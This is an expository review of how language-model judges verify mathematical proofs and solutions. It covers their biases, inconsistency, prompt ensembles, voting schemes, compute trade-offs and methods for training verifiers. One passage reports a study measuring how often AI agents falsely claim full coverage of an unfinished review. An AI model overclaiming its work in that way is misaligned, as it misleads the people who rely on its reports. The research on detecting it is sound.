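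In the second example, the proof didn't cover every case, but the judge invented the missing justification and passed the proof without reporting the gap. The same thing could happen with a proof that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 3 for every whole number *n*. The expression equals (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), and a proof might cover the cases where *n* leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3 but omit remainder 2. A capable judge immediately works out that *n* + 1 is divisible by 3 in that case and concludes that the argument works. The statement is true and the judge's mathematics is right, but the proof is incomplete.

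Naik and colleagues found both failures in all the models. GPT-OSS-120B caught both errors when the prompt told it what kind of fault to look for, so the failures are not simply due to a lack of ability. The second failure even depends on ability, since a judge must be able to complete the argument to silently repair it.

A judge can also ignore the reasoning and assess only the final result. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in model judges, calls this "fallacy oversight". It is especially damaging for proofs because the problem usually states what to prove. Correct and flawed attempts therefore end with the same true statement, and a judge that looks only at the ending cannot tell them apart.

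### When a strict prompt rejects correct proofs

One of the three prompts, called GIMO, demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation. It brought false acceptance close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had the largest drop in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It lost 27.3 points, so if it accepted no more flawed proofs than before, the share of correct proofs it accepted must have fallen by at least 54.6 points.

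Naik and colleagues suspect that step-by-step grading makes a model overlook the structure of the whole proof. An assertion that looks unsupported at one step may follow from a case proved later. Grading standards probably matter too. Every written proof leaves something out, and a grader has to decide which gaps a competent reader can fill. The judge that completed the missing case was too lenient, but a judge that requires a reason for every line of algebra will fail proofs that human experts gave full marks.

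Rejecting a flawed proof also doesn't show that the judge found the flaw. It could have objected to a harmless abbreviation in the second line and missed the false lemma in the tenth, and the rejection would still count as a success. Naik and colleagues note that the strict prompt's near-zero false acceptance could reflect careful reading or a habit of rejecting most proofs. The human grades alone aren't enough to tell which, because they don't mark where the errors are.

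Khalifa and colleagues found that changing even a few words in the instruction could move a judge's F1 score on ProcessBench by 3 to 4 points. When two judges' scores differ by only that much, the gap may therefore be due to the prompt's wording.

### When one step's verdict affects the next

A generative judge writes its verdicts in order, and each verdict becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that after marking one step incorrect, such a verifier was more likely to mark later steps incorrect too. They call this step label interference and list it as a limitation of generative verifiers, including the ones they trained.

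They don't report how often a judge's first verdict influences its later ones, and this is hard to measure by counting rejected steps. A judge that rejects both step 1 and step 2 of the baker's solution may have let the first verdict influence the second, or it may count a correct division of a wrong number as an error. Changing the first verdict and having the model rewrite everything after it would distinguish the two explanations.

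Interference does little harm when the user only wants a verdict on the whole solution, since one rejected step is enough to fail it. It matters more when a program combines step scores. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that deserve 0.95 each, but the judge misreads the first and gives it 0.4. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives 0.34. If the misreading also lowers the next two scores to 0.6, the product falls to 0.14, and in best-of-N selection that could be enough for a wrong solution to be selected instead.

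### Scores that hide doubt

A judge's score would be a good measure of confidence if it were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the solutions with a score of 0.7 were correct. Khalifa and colleagues found that their "yes" and "no" scores clustered near 0 and 1. They attribute this to language models' general overconfidence and to the use of single words, whose probabilities tend to be very high or very low.

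The timing of the question probably adds to the effect. By the time the model has to answer whether the solution is correct, it has already written a verification chain, which normally ends in a conclusion. The "yes" or "no" mostly repeats that conclusion, so a score of 0.99 indicates that the chain ended in acceptance, not that 99 out of 100 such solutions are correct.

A judge might accept a proof in seven runs out of ten, with a score of 0.99 each time, and reject it in the other three, with a score of 0.01. Any one of these scores would suggest near certainty. The average over all ten runs, about 0.70, would show that the verdict varies between runs. But this average measures how often the judge accepts the proof, which may be far from the probability that the proof is correct.

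Scores from other kinds of model can be more informative. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability that an answer meets a given grading criterion. When Jev judged a set of chemistry answers five times, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once with one form of the question and 3.3% with another. Every change was on an item whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5, so the probability identified the unstable verdicts. In a smaller check, a language model called Luna judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. Neither result shows whether the stable verdicts were right.

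### Majority opinion and expert authority

Irrelevant statements can also change a judge's answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added false claims that most people favored a wrong answer, or that an authority had endorsed it. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it, with three ordinary ones. The claims about what most people favored had a large effect when the models judged pairs of chat-style responses. In one set, DeepSeek-R1's agreement with human preferences fell from 73% to 37%, and Llama 3.3's fell from 75% to 19%.

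The results were different for mathematics questions with ten options and one correct answer. The table shows accuracy before and after each false claim.

| Model | Before majority claim | After | Before expert claim | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 37% | 37% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 54% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 37% | 41% | 29% |
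| GPT-4o | 55% | 56% | 53% | 43% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist these influences better on factual questions. In mathematics, the evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek-R1, which could answer nearly all the questions anyway. The distilled model's score fell 19 points when it was given the expert claim, a larger drop than for Llama 3.3, the model it was made from. On chemistry questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 91% to 78%. In one chemistry example that Wang and colleagues examined, it first reached the correct answer, then gave it up in favor of the cited authority.

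The smaller differences may be noise, since the distilled model's accuracy on mathematics questions with nothing added ranged from 37% to 57% across the paper's four experiments. After the majority claim, 37% of GPT-4o's answers changed, though its accuracy hardly did. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness and don't report how often a model changes its answer when the question stays the same, so we can't tell how many of those changes the claim caused.

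These models were also choosing among options rather than checking one worked solution. A solution can contain similar cues, such as "by a well-known theorem" before a statement that no theorem supports. If judges defer to a named authority when they are unsure, they may accept such a step too, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Judges that compare two responses also tend to favor one position, though not always the same one. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that most judges favored the first response. Wang and colleagues found that the DeepSeek models favored the last. In one set of pairs, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better response 93% of the time when it came second and 39% of the time when it came first. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 85% and 60%.

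Position can't affect the verdict when a judge sees only one solution, but a related finding might still apply. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses being compared made the DeepSeek models favor the later one more strongly. Wang and colleagues think these models treat earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as the conclusion. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models constantly write phrases like the inserted one, so a judge that reads their unedited work may give it credit for sounding reflective.

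### Does a judge favor its own answers?

The 2023 paper on MT-Bench also tested whether judges prefer their own responses, but it had too little data to tell. When a judge prefers its own chat response, it is hard to know whether the judge is biased or the response is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and code. Eleven judges compared their own responses with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

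When Qwen2.5-72B got a competition mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to do this more often. Yet among the mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right in about 97% of the cases where it preferred its own, because it was seldom the model in error. For example, if it were right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, it might prefer its own answer in 930 of those and in 34 of the 40 where it was wrong. Its preference for its own answer would then be correct 96% of the time, but it would miss 85% of its own mistakes.

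Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this has nothing to do with whose answer it is. A model that got a question wrong may be a poor judge of any answer to it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer fixed. If *s*(*A*, *B*) is the probability that the judge prefers *A* to *B*, the self-preference on one question is

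$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer},\ \text{reference}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer},\ \text{reference})$$

Here the judge compares each wrong answer with the same better answer, the reference. If it picks its own wrong answer over the reference 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured when they repeated four earlier studies, and about half the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Gemma-2 9B chose its own inferior response 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior responses. For Qwen2.5 models on the same set, this difference was about zero or slightly negative up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion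 and 11.9 points at 32 billion.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the judge's uncertainty on questions it can't answer, but shared mistakes would produce the same result. If the judge and another model both wrongly calculate that the baker fills 8 bags, the judge will favor the other model's 8 for the same reason as its own, and the subtraction removes that preference. The control therefore isolates the judge's preference for its own text, but it doesn't distinguish guessing from confident errors.

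The two papers also differ on whether reasoning helps. The 86% figure comes from judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first reduced the preference for wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference once they applied their control. Both could be right if reasoning helps a judge spot wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. That would still be useful to someone who only wants to avoid accepting wrong answers.

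Judges don't always need a plausible mistake to go wrong, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that some have accepted answers with no content.

### Random and systematic error

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) divides the unreliability of judges into four layers: random change between identical runs; systematic bias, such as a preference for the first response; sensitivity to the prompt's wording and to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words; and disagreement between different judge models. Asking the same judge the same question several times and taking a majority vote helps only with the random changes.

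Two hypothetical judges each accept 20% of flawed proofs when asked once. The first has a 20% chance of accepting any flawed proof, independently each time. The second always accepts the same fifth of the flawed proofs, perhaps because those proofs rely on a false rule it has learned, and always rejects the rest.

| On flawed proofs | Random judge | Systematic judge |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, one run | 20% | 20% |
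| Same verdict in three runs | 52% | 100% |
| False acceptance, majority of 11 runs | 1% | 20% |

Taking repeated votes can correct some errors by a judge that changes its verdict, even though such a judge looks less reliable. Voting helps little when a judge is very consistent but has mediocre accuracy, because it mostly repeats the same mistakes.

Much of real judges' inconsistency is concentrated on a minority of cases. Naik and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B for up to seven verdicts on each proof and found that the share of proofs with unanimous verdicts fell only slowly as they collected more verdicts. If every proof had the same chance of getting a verdict that differed from the judge's usual one, a judge that was unanimous on 85% of proofs after three runs would be unanimous on only about 68% after seven. If the judge instead always gave the same verdict on 80% of the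 proofs and tossed a coin for the rest, the share would fall from 85% to about 80%.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often a judge changed its verdict on a different task. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent hadn't finished a review, and decided whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. It judged each case eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Overall, 2.3% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their case. These differences were concentrated in certain cases. If they had been spread evenly, only about 83% of cases would have been unanimous. In 43 of the 69 disputed cases, the verdicts were split over whether the report had claimed full coverage or just failed to mention the gap.

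On disputed cases, voting helps only when the judge reaches the correct verdict in more than half of its runs. If it accepts a particular flawed proof in 80% of runs, a majority vote over three runs accepts it about 90% of the time, and a vote over eleven runs about 99% of the time, so voting makes the verdict more consistent but also more often wrong. Naik and colleagues use an ensemble of differently worded prompts to try to change which verdict the judge favors, which repeating one prompt can't do.

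A user can see how much of a judge's error is random by running it repeatedly, even without knowing which proofs are correct. Measuring systematic error requires proofs with existing grades that are more reliable than the judge's. For olympiad problems, that usually means paying experts, who don't always agree.

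## What better prompts, repeated votes and more computation achieve

A user with an unreliable judge can rewrite the prompt, ask the judge several times, or spend the money on generating more solutions instead. None of these changes the model's weights. The second premise of the case for training a verifier is that cheaper remedies are not enough, and it is false if these methods remove most of the errors.

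### Asking for the first wrong step

The easiest change is to ask for the verdict in a different form. QwQ-32B-Preview did far better in the tests by Khalifa and colleagues when they asked it for the first wrong step. The table compares the models' scores under each set of instructions with their scores after fine-tuning.

| Judge and instructions | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, verdict on every step | 40.1 | 36.6 |
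| QwQ-32B-Preview, one yes or no | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, first wrong step | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, verdict on every step | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one yes or no | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, first wrong step | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, fine-tuned | 87.3 | 85.7 |

The paper compares the fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview with the untrained version given a yes-or-no prompt, and the fine-tuned model scores 22.5 and 17.7 points higher. These gains shrink to 7.7 and 4.2 points when the untrained version gets the best prompt. They grow to 33.0 and 36.6 points when it has to give a verdict on every step, which is the format of the chains used for fine-tuning. The apparent effect of training therefore ranges from 4 to 37 points, depending on the untrained version's prompt.

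For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the better instructions accounted for only a third to a half of the improvement, and fine-tuning still added about 9 points. Choosing the best of three prompts by their results on the test solutions slightly overstates the benefit of prompting. But about 17% of the untrained judges' verdicts with the best prompt were invalid, and a second attempt might have produced valid verdicts in some of those cases.

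The paper doesn't explain why QwQ-32B-Preview did so badly when it had to label every step. Small errors may have added up. If one rejected step is enough to reject a whole solution, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps will reject about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

### Searching for prompts with graded proofs

Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the prompts. They began with the 200 IMO-GradingBench proofs described earlier, 140 of which were flawed. Because the human marks don't show where the errors are, they had GPT-5 Mini compare each flawed proof with the correct solution and the marking scheme, and describe what was wrong. They checked 15 of the descriptions themselves.

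Claude Code then wrote prompts, ran them on GPT-OSS-120B, and revised them, aiming to find, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt that led the judge to the described error. The resulting 12 prompts together exposed 137 of the 140 errors, while the strictest prompt alone exposed only 108. Under one prompt, called Proof Repair, the model must fix the proof and reject it if it needed any concrete fix, so gaps that the model tends to fill silently become grounds for rejection. Under another, the judge must look for a small counterexample to every lemma.

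With the same 12 prompts, Qwen3.5-35B caught 90 of the 140 errors. About 85% of its objections matched the descriptions, so it gave a matching objection for about 76 errors, a little more than half of the total. The claim that small models already have most of the ability they need therefore fits GPT-OSS-120B better than Qwen3.5-35B.

These prompts are too strict to use as they are. The worst rejected 37.3% of correct proofs, and even more would be rejected if a proof had to pass all 12. If each prompt independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, 72% of correct proofs would fail at least one.

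The researchers therefore ran a second search for the highest balanced accuracy on the 200 proofs, varying both the prompts and the number of approvals a proof needs to pass. After 30 rounds, several combinations let GPT-OSS-120B match GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The researchers tested the leading combinations on 400 more proofs and kept the best.

The winner uses eight prompts in twelve calls. A general prompt, which asks for a mark from 0 to 7 and accepts only a 7, runs five times. The other seven run once each:

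- One looks for the first invalid step.
- One tries to refute the proof but ignores trivial gaps.
- One compares what the proof shows with what the problem asked.
- One sorts doubtful claims into fatal and minor.
- One checks the conditions of every theorem used.
- Two apply standards specific to a field of mathematics.

A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls approve it. The general prompt has five votes and the other prompts have seven in total, so neither group can pass a proof alone.

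On ProofBench, asking Qwen3.5-35B different questions in separate prompts raised its balanced accuracy to 85.2%, from 75.5% with the best of the three standard prompts, and its verdict consistency to 92.0%, from 76.8%. Merging the prompts into a single long one gave results close to the standard prompt's. Running the best single prompt twelve times, even with its best voting threshold, also gave lower accuracy and consistency than the separate prompts. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking different questions separately.

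The remaining errors matter on hard problems. On all of IMO-GradingBench, including the 200 proofs used for tuning, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. At those rates, if one proof in ten is correct, only about 41% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

### Is a judge tuned on labels still zero-shot?

The ensemble counts as a zero-shot judge, since nobody changed the model's weights and the prompts contain no graded examples. But the researchers used 600 graded proofs to choose the prompts, and some information from those grades ended up in the wording. One prompt tells the judge to be lenient about computational details in geometry and strict about missing cases in number theory and combinatorics. This may match how olympiad graders work, or it may reflect which of the 200 proofs happened to be flawed. An earlier prompt from the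 error-finding search included a warning about removing an edge from a star-shaped graph, although the researchers had asked for prompts that weren't tied to particular proofs.

This search can't be run in a field with no graded solutions. It needs more labels than an ordinary prompt but fewer than a trained verifier such as that of Khalifa and colleagues, which used about 8,000 step labels. Unlike fine-tuning, which has to be repeated for each model, it produces prompts that can be reused with other models. The search used only GPT-OSS-120B as its judge, yet the ensemble also improved the other three open models.

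The gains on ProofBench and ProofArena suggest that the prompts do more than fit quirks of the tuning set. However, Naik and colleagues don't say which datasets the 400 selection proofs came from, so some of the test proofs may have influenced the choice. All three datasets consist of competition problems, so the results don't show how well the prompts would work on research mathematics.

### What five votes are worth

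Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and gives five independent verdicts on a proof. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right about 94% of the time. If it makes the same errors every time, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%.

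Real judges fall between these two cases. Suppose half of a judge's errors recur on every vote, so that it is always wrong on 10% of proofs and wrong one time in nine on the rest. A single verdict is again right 80% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 89% of the time, and more votes can't raise that above 90%.

Asking several different models might make the errors less alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On one dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the two other datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

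Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

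People disagree about many of these sentences, and Kohli counted any disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error. Errors in proofs are more clear-cut, so judges' mistakes may be less correlated in mathematics. The result still shows that we can't assume models from different companies make different mistakes.

### Rejecting on any reported flaw

A majority vote gives approvals and objections equal weight. But a judge often approves a proof because it missed a flaw, while an objection points to a specific fault. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore reject a proof if any one of several checks reports an error.

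On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of correct proofs and about 32% of flawed ones in a single check. The table shows what three checks would achieve at those rates if the checks were independent.

| | One check | Majority of three | All three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 92% | 98% | 78% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 32% | 24% | 3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 87% | 87% |
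| Share of accepted proofs that are correct, if 10% of all proofs are | 24% | 31% | 73% |

Majority voting and the strict rule have the same balanced accuracy, but on hard problems a proof accepted under the strict rule is far more likely to be correct. However, the strict rule rejects about a fifth of the correct proofs. *Pessimistic Verification* found that majority voting on real, correlated checks made almost no difference, while the strict rule kept improving as the number of checks grew.

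The most efficient version in the study reads the whole proof first. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately, then each quarter. It makes at most seven checks and stops at the first fault it finds, which saves money on proofs with obvious errors. Without any training, it cut GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 32% to 16%, but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 14%. It also improved the checking more per token than raising the model's reasoning effort.

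Every additional check under the strict rule gives the judge another chance to reject a correct proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also requires every run to accept, and it treats the number of runs as a setting users can adjust to suit their tolerance for each kind of error.

How much harm this does depends on the judge. Huang, Tang and colleagues read some of the rejections that the benchmark counted as mistakes. Of 20 rejections by the small Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless. Of 20 by GPT-5, 2 were baseless, 9 identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, and 9 concerned minor faults. If that review is right, the benchmark underrates strong judges. But the researchers were assessing their own method. They also concentrated on rejected proofs, so they would not have found grading errors that made the judge look better than it was.

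### More checks or more solutions?

Repeated checking takes a lot of computation when there are many solutions. According to the same paper, DeepSeek's systems for writing proofs check every candidate 64 times, so one olympiad problem can take thousands of calls.

For problems with a short final answer, there is an alternative that needs no judge. The model solves the problem many times, and the user takes the most common answer. Researchers usually call this self-consistency, though it concerns agreement among solutions and not among verdicts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared it with checking at equal computing cost. With one model as both solver and judge, they measure the cost as

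$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Here *S* is the number of solutions, *V* is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. If a check is twice as long as a solution, 8 solutions with 32 checks each take 8 × (1 + 64) = 520 units of computation, enough to produce 520 solutions without checks. Earlier comparisons held the number of solutions fixed and ignored the computation used for checking, which made checking look efficient.

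In the table, the multiples are relative to the computation voting over solutions needed to reach its best result.

| Model and checking method | Problems | Cost to match voting | Gain over voting | Cost of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
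| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256× |

Voting works better when computation is limited because every new solution adds a vote. It stops improving at around 128 solutions, since more votes can't help when the most common answer is wrong. If 20% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and 40% reach the same wrong one, voting will pick the wrong answer. A judge that accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones would leave 18% of the original solutions with the right answer and 12% with that wrong one, so the right answer would win. This is why checking helps most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, checking with the trained Llama nearly doubled the success rate of voting, but it used 256 times as much computation.

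The smaller gains are uncertain. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems and 64 from GPQA Diamond, so gains of 1.7% and 2.5% come to about two problems each. They also set λ from the token limits instead of measuring how long the checks were. The prompted Llama judge for MATH had two examples in its prompt, so it wasn't strictly zero-shot.

The same study offers some of the clearest evidence in favor of training. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own solutions on MATH, the fine-tuned version matched the prompted one with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation. The prompted judge's verdicts were so noisy that it needed many per solution. Better general judges should need fewer, and Singhi and colleagues expect checking to take less computation as models improve at it.

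A user who has a model check solutions has to divide the computing budget between generating solutions and checking them. For the trained Llama judge, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.39. A budget 100 times larger would therefore be best used on about 14 times as many solutions, with about 6 times as many checks of each.

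### Later comparisons at equal cost

Research from 2026 mostly supports the finding that other methods rarely do better than generating extra solutions when computation is limited. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared planning, debate, verification and self-correction with repeated sampling in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the same number of tokens, repeated sampling did better than Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model criticizes its own answer and tries again.

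Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a checking system made from general open models. One model rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps, others judge each step, and the system declines to answer unless the argument passes. On 100 GPQA questions, the system wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question, compared with 5,284 for a single solution, so the researchers compared it with a vote over eight solutions, which takes about as much writing. Each method answered about 35% of the time. The checking system was right on 87.6% of its answers and the vote on 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the test does not establish which is more accurate. A vote over 30 solutions, at 1.57 times the checking system's total token budget, answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7%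 of those.

In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the rewriting model failed to produce valid steps. A simpler check of the original solution might therefore have done better for the money, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test one.

Comparing solutions in pairs may also make checking more efficient. *$V_1$* (2026) has a model do this with its own solutions instead of scoring them one at a time, and reports better results with the same amount of computation. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, so the method selects which pairs to compare. It can't help a user who has only one solution to check.

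Proofs have no short answer to vote on, so generating more solutions is mostly not an alternative to checking them. The user needs a judge, and the relevant comparison is between many calls to a general model and one call to a trained verifier. If each call took ten seconds on one processor, twelve calls would take 110 seconds more per proof than one. Khalifa and colleagues' longest fine-tuning run took four and a half hours, so using the trained verifier would save that much time after about 150 proofs, not counting the effort of obtaining labels and training examples. This assumes that one call to the trained verifier is as accurate as twelve calls to the general model.

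## How models are trained to verify and what the training changes

Developers train verifiers in three main ways. They teach a model to score each step, teach it to imitate written checks that reached the right verdict, or reward it for correct verdicts without prescribing how it reasons. All three methods need solutions whose errors are already labeled, and much recent work is about getting those labels without paying people to read the solutions.

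### Scoring each step

The first method turns a language model into a classifier. As *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes, developers typically replace the component that predicts the next token with one that outputs the probability that the step the model has just read is correct. The training data marks each step with a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is wrong, and training reduces the binary cross-entropy:

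$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log P_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-P_i)\Big]$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of labelled steps, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the label of step *i*, and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the model's probability that the step is correct.

The baker's solution would have two labels, a 1 for step 0 and a 0 for step 1, because the labels usually stop at the first error. If the model gives these steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, the loss is 1.55. If it lowers the second probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.31. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss over many such solutions.

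Each label carries little information. A label can mark 72 − 16 = 64 as wrong, but it doesn't give the correct answer, 56. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, also notes that a label records whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. If the baker's solution had started by observing that 24 is even, that step would get a 1 even though it doesn't help solve the problem.

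Classifiers therefore tend to need a lot of data. Khalifa and colleagues trained one from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on all of PRM800K, using about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions. They had the model predict a plus or minus sign after each step instead of adding a new component, but the objective was the same.

A classifier also has to score a solution without writing out any reasoning, so it can miss errors that take some thought to find. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a man buys two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution being judged uses $10 as the full price of the pair, so its discounted total is $8 instead of $16. A trained classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999.

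### Learning from written checks

Zhang and colleagues proposed training a verifier to write out its check. Their method, GenRM, keeps the objective that language models already use, which is to predict the next token. For a verification chain with tokens *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>T</sub>, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(v_t \mid \text{problem, solution}, v_1,\ldots,v_{t-1})$$

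The chain ends with the question of whether the answer is correct, followed by "Yes" or "No". Every token in the chain counts towards the loss, so the model learns from an example of how to find the error as well as from the verdict. The simplest version of GenRM writes only the "Yes" or "No", which makes it much like a classifier, and it did about as well as one or slightly better. Adding the written reasoning improved performance much more.

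The method needs good checks to imitate. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of solutions to GSM8K problems, and threw out those with the wrong verdict. But a model that guesses will get the verdict right half the time, so many worthless checks would pass this filter. They therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, but left the reference out of the training examples, so the verifier had to learn to produce the same reasoning without it. Training on these checks produced better verifiers, and so did using several checks of each solution, perhaps because the mistakes in individual checks partly cancelled out.

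They also trained the verifier to solve problems by adding a second loss for correct solutions. This improved its checking, but too much solution data made it worse.

A verifier made from Gemma-2 9B then chose among solutions that Gemini 1.0 Pro had written to GSM8K problems, which raised the share of problems solved from 73% with a single solution to 93.4%. The verifier did better than an untrained Gemini 1.0 Pro judge, although Gemini was the more capable model and both took a vote over 32 checks. Gemini had also written the training checks, so the verifier didn't learn from a stronger model than the judge. But it benefited indirectly from the reference solutions, which the judge never saw.

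This verifier was trained and mostly tested on grade-school problems, but it also helped on competition mathematics. Using it to choose among solutions raised the share of MATH problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. Neither Gemma nor Gemini 1.0 Pro was a reasoning model, so these gains don't show how much training would improve a judge that already checks its work at length.

The trained verifier was also far from certain in some cases. It caught the streaming error easily, with an average score of 0.0015 over 32 checks, but it averaged 0.438 on a MATH solution that simplified the equation of a line incorrectly. If each check scored close to 0 or 1, about 14 of the 32 checks accepted the wrong solution, so a user who ran only one check would have had a good chance of accepting it.

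### ThinkPRM's thousand checks

Khalifa and colleagues applied the same approach to reasoning models, and called the result ThinkPRM. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Take problems and solutions from PRM800K, where people have already labelled the steps.
2. Ask QwQ-32B-Preview to critique each step, label it "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, and stop at the first incorrect one. Sample four checks per solution.
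3. Discard a check if any label is missing, if any label disagrees with the human one, or if the check is longer than 4,096 tokens.
4. Delete whatever the model wrote after its last label, and continue until there are 1,000 checks, split about evenly between correct and incorrect solutions.
5. Fine-tune a reasoning model to reproduce these checks.

The resulting examples are short, with an average of 1,037 tokens and a maximum of 3,669. Each ends once the last step has its label, so none includes second thoughts about a finished check. The recipe therefore teaches a model to stop when the check is done, as well as to judge steps accurately.

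Matching every human step label is much stricter than matching the final verdict. A judge guessing at random would match all the labels on a nine-step solution once in 512 attempts on average, but would get a yes-or-no verdict right half the time. Khalifa and colleagues compared the two tests as filters for training data by fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the checks that passed each one. The filter on human step labels kept 65,000 checks, and the filter on final answers kept 128,000. The second set produced a substantially worse verifier in guided search on MATH problems, although it was almost twice as large.

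The 1,000 checks contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. The recipe probably used more human labels than that, because the filter also used labels for solutions whose checks it rejected. Even so, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than classifiers trained on about 100 times as many labels. Increasing the training set to 65,000 checks made ThinkPRM better still at choosing among solutions to MATH problems.

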